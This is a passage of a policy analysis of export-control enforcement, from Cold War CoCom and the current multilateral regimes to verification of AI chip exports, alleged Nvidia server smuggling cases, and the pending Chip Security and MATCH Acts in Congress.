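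The scandal was awkward for Washington because, as Bown (2023) recounts, President Reagan had announced plans in January 1987 to make American export controls less restrictive compared with those of Europe and Japan. Members of Congress now demanded trade penalties. American and allied officials hoped that tougher enforcement in CoCom would dissuade them, but the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trade for three years and, with some exceptions, barred both companies and their parents from federal contracts for the same period.

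Allied governments investigated their own exporters and found more offences. Bown concludes that few NATO members seem to have been enforcing their laws adequately. Japan's reforms appear to have lasted at least a few years, as the National Academies found nearly three years after the scandal that the Japanese government was committed to a far more rigorous and visible system than before. The timing suggests that American anger and public embarrassment led to stricter enforcement after nearly four decades of committee meetings had not.

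### The common standard

CoCom members met in January 1988 to rebuild confidence in the committee. They agreed to toughen enforcement and control fewer goods, according to a press report from the time, *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*. The allies had made a similar bargain in 1954, when they accepted better enforcement in return for a shorter list.

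The new effort centred on a "common standard level of effective protection". A working group listed what an effective licensing and enforcement system should contain, and CoCom's executive committee approved the list. Each government then submitted an analysis of its own system, and the group summarised where members needed to improve. In June 1990 all members agreed to comply fully by April 1991.

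Members insisted that their systems had to be equally effective but did not have to be identical. This was sensible, since Norway did not need a bureaucracy as large as America's, but it left no objective test of effectiveness. The National Academies found it difficult to identify specific deficiencies in any country's system because judgements of effectiveness were subjective. Governments also assessed their own systems, though their partners read the results.

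Members had an incentive to meet the common standard. They were negotiating licence-free trade in controlled goods among themselves, and all accepted in principle that some items should stay under licence until the target date for the standard. A member with weak enforcement was therefore delaying easier trade for everyone. CoCom also asked countries outside the committee to adopt similar safeguards, and the United States rewarded some of them with easier licensing. The common standard was barely tested, because the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, eight months after the target date.

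Governments had reason to look beyond the text of their laws, because firms' behaviour depended heavily on enforcement. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, another part of the 1987 study, found that American applications for individual licences rose from 71,369 in 1981 to 122,606 in 1985, faster than high-technology exports. Many small exporters had not known they needed a licence until customs officers began seizing shipments. Compliance abroad was much worse. American companies and their foreign affiliates made about 90% by value of the requests to re-export American goods, which suggests independent foreign firms either didn't know the American rules or ignored them. Most CoCom governments refused to help enforce those rules.

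According to the same study, officials were spreading their efforts too thinly. Two-thirds of a sample of American licence applications were for goods so unimportant that any CoCom country could have sent them to China without asking the committee. "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs," a US customs officer stationed abroad told the panel.

### Did CoCom hold the Soviet Union back?

American officials tried several times to measure CoCom's effect. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export control work, estimated that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Lind and Mastanduno report a later, gloomier Defense Department calculation that Soviet acquisition of Western technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Their source is a 1985 CIA report.

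The second estimate drew on the Farewell documents, Soviet records that French intelligence obtained from a source inside the KGB. According to these records, about 70% of the Western items that the Soviets sought and obtained were under some form of export control. But the records also suggest that the Soviets met only about a third of their requirements each year. Intelligence sources estimated that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for technology they bought illegally. The National Academies panel concluded that controls hindered such efforts and raised their cost, but rarely stopped them completely.

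Nobody knows how fast the lead would have shrunk without controls, so the shrinkage does not show that they were useless. The lead may also have shrunk for reasons unrelated to smuggling. If the Soviets were 11 years behind in 1975 and five in 1985, they covered 16 years of American progress in ten. That is hard to reconcile with Lind and Mastanduno's argument that Soviet factories were bad at absorbing foreign technology, since managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process. The estimate may describe a few military uses better than the industry as a whole.

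Soviet inefficiency also makes it hard to credit CoCom with the West's remaining lead, because the Soviet Union might have lagged by several years even with free access to Western machines. The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet use of Western technology in detail, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

Dollar estimates are no firmer. A 1985 study for the Defense Department examined 79 militarily important cases, mostly rejected applications to export directly to the Soviet bloc. It estimated that the Soviets would have saved $6.6–13.3 billion over 13 years if Washington had approved them, and that NATO would have had to spend slightly more than that in response. The study did not examine whether the Soviets had obtained the same technology elsewhere, or whether they could have used it. The National Academies panel asked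 for the data behind the estimates but did not get them. It also found no support in the text for a more widely quoted figure of $20–50 billion a year.

The Defense Department was pressing for tighter controls in these years, and both large savings and large losses helped its case. CoCom probably delayed the Soviet military by a few years in some fields, and its enforcement failures probably shortened that delay.

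### Refusals and undercutting in the present regimes

The four current regimes rely mainly on denial notifications, in which a government tells fellow members that it has refused a licence. These notifications are meant to prevent undercutting, in which one member sells a buyer what another has refused. None of the regimes reviews sales in advance.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined all four regimes in *Nonproliferation* (2002). The table gives the rules and practice GAO described, along with the notice of undercutting that Wassenaar's founding text requires. The regimes may have changed their procedures since then.

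| Regime | Deadline for reporting refusals | Before or after undercutting | Reports of approved sales | How refusals reached members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | None | Consult first | No | Electronically, in about two days |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | None | Consult first | No | On paper, monthly |
| Australia Group | None | Consult first | No | On paper, weekly |
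| Wassenaar Arrangement | 60 days for sensitive items; every six months for the rest | Notify afterwards | Sensitive items, every six months | Electronically |

Under the "no undercut" rule in the first three regimes, a member must consult the government that refused a sale before approving it. This gives that government a chance to explain what it knows about the buyer, but if the two still disagree, nobody can stop the sale. Wassenaar members do not have to consult. A government that approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member has refused in the past three years must tell the others within 60 days, but the goods may arrive before it does.

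Wassenaar has the weakest rule on undercutting, but it is the only regime that collects reports of approved sales. The other three have a stricter rule but no information to check it with. In May 2002 the United States proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group report their approvals too, but other members worried about revealing business secrets. One State Department official told GAO that such reports were unnecessary because members were "self-policing", though Toshiba's experience with the French suggests that members do not reliably police themselves.

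### How well members reported

GAO found that Wassenaar members reported only about 36% of their export refusals on time. The regime's secretariat objected that its database was still incomplete, so the true figure may have been higher. Delays matter because a refused buyer can try another supplier, and the chair of one regime said that even a month's delay gave a country more than enough time to do so.

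In each regime, between 45% and 65% of the members had never reported a refusal. Three countries accounted for 66% of the 951 reports in all four regimes combined. The members that reported nothing were not necessarily breaking the rules. Some received few applications for controlled goods. Australia, France and Japan also discouraged firms from applying when a refusal was likely, which left no formal refusal to report. As with an unreported refusal, other members then never learn that a suspicious buyer has been asking.

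Between 1996 and 2002 the United States also failed to tell the Australia Group about 27 export licences it had refused, including some for buyers in China, India and Syria. Fifteen were for chemicals that could be used to make toxic agents. The State Department argued that it had refused the licences for reasons unrelated to chemical and biological weapons, but officials of the group said it should have reported them anyway. State Department staff could find a notice within minutes for the two regimes with electronic systems, but took six months to produce the same kind of information for the other two, whose notices were kept on paper.

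Members also applied the same rules differently. The European Union adopted Wassenaar's list changes of December 2000 within three months, while the United States took 15 months to adopt all of them. Some governments could use a catch-all control only if they proved that the exporter knew about a weapons programme, while for others suspicion was enough. Argentina joined Wassenaar in 1996 but had no controls on dual-use goods in force until June 2000.

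The clearest breach that GAO described was Russia's sale of nuclear fuel for India's Tarapur reactors. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed not to supply countries that kept some nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors, but Russia said that a safety exemption covered the sale. At a special meeting in December 2000, 32 of 34 members declared that the sale would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia shipped the fuel the next month. Several governments and the EU sent formal protests, but nothing more happened within the regime. Better reporting would not have prevented the sale, since everybody knew about it in advance.

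The State Department replied that the audit had found no shortcomings that mattered for non-proliferation. That is hard to accept after Tarapur, but the regimes did have some effect. Officials credited the Missile Technology Control Regime with helping to end missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Taiwan, though diplomacy and other pressure also played a part.

Newer assessments do not suggest that trust has improved. Lind and Mastanduno write that Russia has used Wassenaar's information exchange to gather intelligence, which gives other members a reason to report as little as they can. Reports without detail are of little use to anyone, but more detailed ones would also help Moscow. In April 2002, GAO had already found that Wassenaar members' reports on approved sales of certain chipmaking machines omitted what the equipment could do and what the buyer wanted it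 for, so other governments could not use them to judge what kind of chips a country would be able to make.

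## How AI chip exports are checked after sale

A licence covers only the sale that the exporter declares, and AI chips are often resold several times after that. Nvidia sells some chips directly to data-centre owners, and others to distributors and to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. The distributors supply resellers, mostly small firms around the world. Many of the buyers are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which belong to none of the four control regimes. Even if every supplier government refuses to license sales to China, chips can still get there through later sales that none of those governments hears about.

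Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia or a server builder is liable for a later diversion only if it knew that the reseller intended one. The seller must ask questions if it sees warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the customer's business, and may not deliberately avoid learning what the reseller intends. Foreign resellers are also liable under American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security can fine them without another government's help, but prosecutors usually need to have them extradited to put them on trial.

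How much Nvidia knew about chip smuggling is disputed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). On December 3, 2026, ten days after Nvidia's board reinstated him, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He says the company did not know at the time. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company, according to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026).

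### Where the chip is

Avellar and Grunewald separate three questions: where a chip is, who uses it, and what they use it for. The table gives their ratings of the main checks, based on their judgement rather than tests.

| Question | Check | In use now? | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it? | Tracing shipping documents | Partly | Low | Forged papers |
| | On-site inspection | Yes | High | Expensive; staged equipment |
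| | Live video inspection | In other fields | Medium | Staged or AI-generated pictures |
| | Random recall of chips | No | High | Needs a register of owners |
| | Timing a chip's replies | Prototype | High | Chip must be installed and online |
| Who uses it? | Thorough customer checks | Yes | Medium | Hidden ownership |
| What for? | Comparing stated use with the customer's business | Partly | Low | Front companies |
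| | Auditing computing power supplied | No | Medium | Customers can use several providers |

A server at a known place can check whether a chip is nearby by timing its reply to a message. Only that chip can reply correctly, because the reply requires a secret key stored inside it. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal must go there and back, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply to a server there. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because the connection may just be slow. A rule should probably require proof that a chip is in a permitted place, and treat a slow or missing reply as grounds for an inspection.

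Checking a chip's location by timing its responses to servers is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the servers. Even the highest estimate is about 0.01 per cent of Nvidia's chip sales in 2025. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is working on its own for the newer Blackwell generation. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for data-centre operators that could indicate which country their chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The timing measurements can be falsified, for example if an attacker takes control of one of the servers that make them.

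A more basic problem is that a timing system cannot locate servers that are still in their boxes, because their chips cannot respond to its signals. Huang told the senators that Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, when it would not let Nvidia's staff inspect boxed servers. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-ship list, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

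Random recall would cover stored chips too. The bureau would choose serial numbers and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a tenth of a company's chips are missing, a recall of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to 18%, and the bureau would have to recall about 230 chips to raise it to 90%.

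Avellar and Grunewald expect recalls to cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, which found that operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, so a recall of 20 would be tolerable, but a recall of 230 would be a serious nuisance. Recalls are therefore better at catching large diversions than small ones. They also require a central register of serial numbers and owners, which the bureau would have to create. The register would depend on foreign governments and firms to cooperate in tracking chips that had been resold abroad.

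Inspectors need records of which chips should be in a company's server room today, but the bureau's licence and export filings list what the company has received over time. Only data centres in one pre-approved category have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to divert Nvidia-equipped servers to China. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, values the servers at at least $2.5 billion. The defendants were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. According to the indictment, the group prepared for an inspection by setting up non-working copies, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, of servers that had already left for China. One defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

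Sun has since pleaded guilty, while Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). On December 8 prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that adds a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Viviani's *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (2026) reports that Shao owns a company that makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao, Liaw and Chang each face three conspiracy counts, for export control violations, smuggling and fraud against the United States. The new charges involve more than 1,000 servers, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive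 Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). The charges against the three remain unproven, and Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing.

If the allegations are true, Avellar and Grunewald's "high" rating for on-site inspections is generous, at least when inspectors only read labels. They recommend that the company submit its representatives' credentials beforehand, and that inspectors check the credentials on arrival, look for signs of tampering and test whether the equipment works. The best test would be to switch on a few servers and check the chips' cryptographic replies, because a copied label cannot produce them.

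### Who uses it

Before a sale, exporters usually collect a customer's name, address, affiliations and accounts. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald would also require the names of owners and directors and the place where the chips will run. Exporters would then use commercial software to search company records for links to restricted buyers. The results depend on how accurate and complete those records are, and a check made before the sale cannot detect later transfers of the chips.

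The most damaging known failure of a customer check involved TSMC. American rules had barred it from making chips for Huawei since 2020, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a TSMC-made chip inside. TSMC had made a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which denied doing any business with Huawei. In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, Chung blames a "basic compliance breach" by TSMC that gave Huawei millions of advanced chips. CSIS has estimated the number at more than 2 million. Huawei's later 910C processor uses two of these chips, so 2 million would be enough for about a million processors, before losses in assembly. American officials thought Huawei could make 200,000 a year in 2025, so the TSMC chips may have been equivalent to five years of production at that rate.

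The US Bureau of Industry and Security put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, and Reuters reported in April that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. The bureau also issued a foundry due diligence rule in January, which requires contract chipmakers to assume that any logic chip of the 16-nanometre generation or newer is a restricted AI processor. They can drop that assumption if the bureau has approved or authorised the designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Chipmakers must also send the bureau quarterly reports on certain designers.

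This rule is probably easier to enforce than any check on finished AI chips, because only a handful of companies can make advanced chips and each has a lot to lose. The owners of a small reseller that breaks the rules can close it and open another firm under a new name. Chung complains that front companies appear faster than regulators can list them.

### What they use it for

A Chinese company can avoid the need to smuggle chips by renting access to them abroad. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Chung writes that the Chinese AI company iFlytek, which is barred from buying Nvidia's chips directly, reportedly used similar ones through Amazon's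 cloud service with the help of intermediaries. Location checks cannot detect this because the chips are in permitted locations.

The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies is meant to limit such rentals, so regulators now need a way to check how much computing power each customer receives. Avellar and Grunewald, who wrote before that rule, suggest audits of cloud providers' billing and usage records. The calculation is

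total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds in use.

A customer that rents 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40% of that speed for 30 days uses about 10²⁴ operations. At that pace, the customer would reach 10²⁵ in around ten months, the level above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk. Providers already keep most of this information for billing. But a customer can divide its work among four providers, each of which sees only a quarter of it, so the audits would work only if providers shared data about their customers.

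Finding out what the customer is computing is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power consumption and network traffic, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Even perfect software would show only that someone was training a model, not whether the model was for an army or a shopping site. Meters built into the chips could count operations independently of the provider. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these meters, and another four years to get them into enough data centres.

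Some of the most worrying uses may not need much computing power. Avellar and Grunewald note that this could be true of work on weapons of mass destruction, so audits that cover only large customers would miss it. Usage audits are therefore more useful for limiting the total computing power that Chinese companies rent than for catching a particular military project.

### How many chips get through

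In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, about 1% of the 14 million that American companies were expected to deploy in the United States in 2025. The years differ and the estimate is very uncertain, but diverted chips are clearly a small part of worldwide sales.

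Smuggled chips may be a large part of China's supply. If Nvidia's chips are two to four times as powerful as Huawei's, 140,000 smuggled Nvidia chips would equal 280,000 to 560,000 Huawei processors, more than American officials expected Huawei to make in 2025. At the low end of smuggling estimates, smuggling would hardly matter. It is therefore unclear from public evidence whether enforcement is a minor detail of the controls or the largest gap in them.

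The Super Micro case suggests that the total is in the upper part of the range. An Nvidia server with eight AI chips costs very roughly $300,000 to $500,000, so $2.5 billion would buy about 5,000 to 8,000 servers, or 40,000 to 67,000 chips. Either that one alleged scheme accounted for a remarkably large share of all smuggling, or the total is higher than the median estimate.

### What one government cannot do alone

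The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security in the 2027 fiscal year, up from $191 million in 2024. The request covers licensing and enforcement for every kind of dual-use export, and is less than a fifth of the reported value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald think it would not close the gap in resources, and also criticise the bureau's outdated technology. In 2023, a single American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Comparable budget figures for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan are hard to find, so partners cannot easily judge whether a government that promises stricter enforcement has the staff to deliver it.

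Even with more money, American inspectors would need the host government's consent to work abroad, and Washington could not compel a Malaysian reseller to show its records without local help. American export filings record what leaves the United States, but many chips go straight from Taiwan to server factories elsewhere in Asia, so other governments hold the useful customs records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest accredited private auditors as a partial substitute for official inspectors. No accreditation system exists yet, and exporters who pay their own auditors might prefer lenient ones.

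Transit countries have begun to act under their own laws. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where servers would end up. Prosecutors could use an ordinary fraud law instead of enforcing an American rule, which may suit other governments that do not want to take sides. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice to export American AI chips or move them through its territory. If officials in both countries shared such notices with each other and with Washington, they could spot a shipment whose paperwork changed along the way.

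Partners have made few public promises to share that kind of information. Taiwan has accepted commitments on diversion in its trade agreement with the United States. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is developing a system to make the use of its computing power more transparent for Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries in the AI supply chain. Chung wants much more, including a network for allied governments to exchange intelligence about front companies and shipping hubs. He acknowledges that allies may hesitate to share sensitive information if they fear Washington will use it as leverage in a trade deal with Beijing.

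Joint enforcement is also harder when countries restrict different buyers. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports one researcher's advice that Taiwan review companies Washington listed before 2022 and decide case by case whether to restrict them too. Until it does, Taiwanese officials may have no grounds under local law to stop a shipment that U.S. officials would seize.

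### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify where exported advanced AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. In July, lawmakers added it and two other chip export measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

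The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) says the text still contains the act and relays a Bloomberg report that Congress is on track to pass the measures within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that, as of December 9, the bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers.

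The act's effect would depend heavily on how the Commerce Department applied it. As drafted, it would allow facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A signed statement would add little, since smugglers already make false ones.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a chipmakers' group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster's account is believable, though, because the company has already built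 a tool that can indicate which country a chip is in.

A more serious objection to checking chips' locations is that it could weaken their security. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that hidden access points or remote off-switches in its chips would give hackers a way in. A location check requires neither, because a chip can answer a timed message without letting anyone control it or read its data. But it does require new software and secret keys, and a flaw in either could affect many data centres at once.

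Buyers also have to trust whoever receives the location data. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or other hidden functions. Customers in friendly countries may dislike telling an American company or agency where their computers are, particularly if those computers do government work. Regulators could reduce the intrusion by collecting only the country each chip is in. That would show whether a chip was in Malaysia or China, but not whether it had moved from an approved data centre to an unapproved one in the same country.

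## Legal pressure on partners that do not align

Chip tracking helps when governments agree on which sales to stop. When a partner government disagrees, the United States can punish it, for example by withholding aid, or directly forbid the foreign company to sell. It tried both during the Cold War, with little success, and Congress is now close to requiring another attempt.

### Threatening to end aid

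The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951 threatened to end "all military, economic, or financial assistance" to any country that let controlled goods go to the Soviet bloc, according to Just Security. It is usually called the Battle Act, after Representative Laurie Battle of Alabama. The United States had to cut off aid if the goods were arms or atomic materials. For other strategic goods, the president could continue aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security.

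Presidents relied on that exception, and no western European ally lost its aid under the act. When a Danish shipyard delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union in 1952 under a contract that predated the act, President Truman let Danish aid continue. But Ceylon, a poor country outside CoCom, agreed in 1952 to sell rubber to China and received no American economic aid until 1956.

In the earlier model's terms, the penalty was very large but its probability was close to zero, at least for an ally. Cutting off Denmark's aid over a single ship would have weakened NATO. The act probably helped American diplomats by letting them blame Congress for their demands. But CoCom was nearly two years old when the act passed, and the Korean War was changing European views at the same time, so the threat probably explains little of the allies' cooperation. The threat also weakened as aid to western Europe declined.

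### The Siberian pipeline

In 1982 the Reagan administration put pressure on companies instead. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres to bring Siberian gas to western Europe, and European firms had contracts to supply much of the equipment. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, the administration barred American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 it extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that used American licences. The most important American part was a General Electric rotor, which British, German and Italian manufacturers needed for their turbines. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a licence to make it.

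European governments told their companies to deliver anyway. Britain used a 1980 law against foreign interference in its trade, and France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to ship its compressors. Washington retaliated by cutting off several of the firms from American goods and technology. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of another Texan company, to deliver seismic equipment meant for the Soviet Union, ruling that the American regulations did not excuse the company from its contract.

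Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13, less than five months after extending them. He announced that the allies had agreed to study their trade policy towards the Soviet bloc, but France said the same day that it was not a party to the agreement. Gas was flowing through the pipeline by 1984.

The timing was bad because the Europeans would have had to break contracts they had already signed. Reagan had also lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so the allies could fairly object that he was asking their manufacturers to make a sacrifice he had spared American farmers. Opposition from American companies, which Martin stresses, also weakened Reagan's position.

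### How American law applies to a Dutch or Japanese machine

Like the 1982 ban, the foreign direct product rule applies American controls to goods made abroad, but it requires a much smaller American input. Suppose ASML builds an immersion lithography machine in the Netherlands for a Chinese factory. The design is largely Dutch, but the machine's electronics contain ordinary chips, and nearly every chip counts as American under the December 2024 version of the rule. One chip is enough to bring the machine under the rule if the machine is of a listed type and is going to China, even though the chip may cost a few dollars and the machine tens of millions.

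Under a separate minimum-content (de minimis) rule, American law applies to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. For most goods going to China, the threshold is 25%. If a Japanese etching machine costs $5 million and contains $600,000 of controlled American parts, the share is 12%, so the rule does not cover it. In December 2024, new rules lowered the threshold to zero for certain chipmaking machines that contain an American-origin chip. If the etching machine is one of these, cutting its American content from 12% to 2% would not exempt it as long as it still contained an American chip.

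ASML's immersion machines also depend on a more substantial American part, a light source made by its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego. The United States needs no unusual legal theory to control the light source, because it is exported from California. The small chip gives American officials a legal claim over the machine, but they could stop its production by blocking exports of the light source.

The December 2024 exemption for Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries with comparable controls depends on the country a machine is exported from. It does not cover South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia, so a Japanese company that ships a listed machine from a factory in Singapore can need a licence that it would not need if it shipped the machine from Japan. The exemption also carries an implicit threat, since the US Commerce Department can withdraw it by amending a regulation.

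The department has recently been more open about punishing governments. In its November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips or a lower status in the American control system. This threat is closer to the Battle Act than to the foreign direct product rule, because it would penalize an entire country for its government's inaction.

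### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would give partners a deadline to adopt controls comparable to America's. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on their machines. The U.S. Senate's *MATCH Act* (2026) is stricter than the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which gives allies more time and the Commerce Department more discretion.

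| Provision | Senate bill | House committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Officials list the equipment and factories | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Exports of listed machines to China | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Servicing of listed machines in China | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
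| Expiry | None | After five years |

The Senate bill covers all immersion lithography machines, several kinds of etching and deposition tools, and everything that already needs a licence for China. Officials would add other equipment if toolmakers in China and the other target countries could not meet 75% of those countries' current demand with tools of a comparable standard. To be comparable, the tools would have to be good enough that chipmakers elsewhere would be indifferent between them and the market leader's. This test of foreign availability is unusually precise, but it would not take immersion lithography machines off the list, because the bill names them outright.

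The House version also asks officials to consider components, including light sources, lasers, optics and the generators that power etching tools. If officials leave out any of the examples it lists, they must explain why to Congress.

Both versions would ban sales of almost any item with American content to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The Senate bill would extend the ban to Chinese toolmakers and their partners, and to every factory belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, including those where SMIC makes older chips. Foreign companies' existing factories in China would be exempt from the countrywide controls, which should protect the Korean memory plants there.

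The Senate's definition of servicing includes repairs, software updates, training, remote diagnosis and troubleshooting advice. A Dutch engineer could therefore need an American licence to answer a Chinese customer's question by video call.

The House version applies to foreign products with any controlled American content, and the Senate version to those with any American content, controlled or not. Both also cover products whose chips were probably designed or made with American technology. Very few modern machines would fall outside these definitions.

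The Senate version sets a deadline of 150 days for allies and the House version 240, but the longest extensions would narrow the gap, to 240 days and 300. If the president signed the act on December 31, 2026, allies would have until May 30 or August 28, 2027, before any extension. In 2023 the Dutch government took 177 days to bring controls into force after announcing them, so it would struggle to meet the shorter deadline even if it wanted to. A longer deadline gives Chinese factories more time to stockpile, and both versions require officials to describe the steps they have taken against stockpiling before they grant an extension.

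If an ally misses the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to the country's machines, either directly or by restricting essential components. The House version specifically mentions removing existing exemptions for allied countries. It would also require the department to write to the chief executives of affected foreign companies about their legal obligations and the penalties, which under American export control law include up to 20 years in prison.

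The penalty in the Senate bill applies only if officials certify that a particular country has not complied, that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could fail to certify despite its duty to do so, and nothing in the bill would then take effect automatically. The House bill imposes new controls by default unless officials certify that every supplier country complies, but it still relies on them to name the countries that do not.

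If an ally later adopts equivalent controls, officials may lift the American ones. If the ally then weakens its controls, officials must reimpose the American ones within 60 days of deciding that it has done so. The House version counts lenient licensing as weakening, so a government could not avoid the American controls by passing a strict law and then approving every application.

The United States would also have to tighten its own controls on the listed machines and factories, which makes the demand fairer than the pipeline ban and, by Martin's reasoning, more credible. The costs at home would be considerable because American toolmakers still sell so much in China.

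### Its route through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In June its sponsor offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 240-day deadline for allies. Press reports in November cited the Senate's 150-day deadline, so either may have survived the negotiations.

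In early December, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The final defence bill nevertheless includes it alongside the Chip Security Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). As of December 9, the act was not law.

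Anger at Nvidia over chip smuggling, which has little to do with Dutch lithography, provided the final push. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to keep chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation from China for at least 18 months. If both measures pass, American officials will be able to tell The Hague that Congress has restricted Nvidia as well as ASML, which would make the H200 sales somewhat less awkward. But the White House supported Nvidia's successful effort to remove a similar chip measure from the previous year's defence bill, so allies may reasonably doubt that it will enforce the new ones strictly.

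### The case for the act

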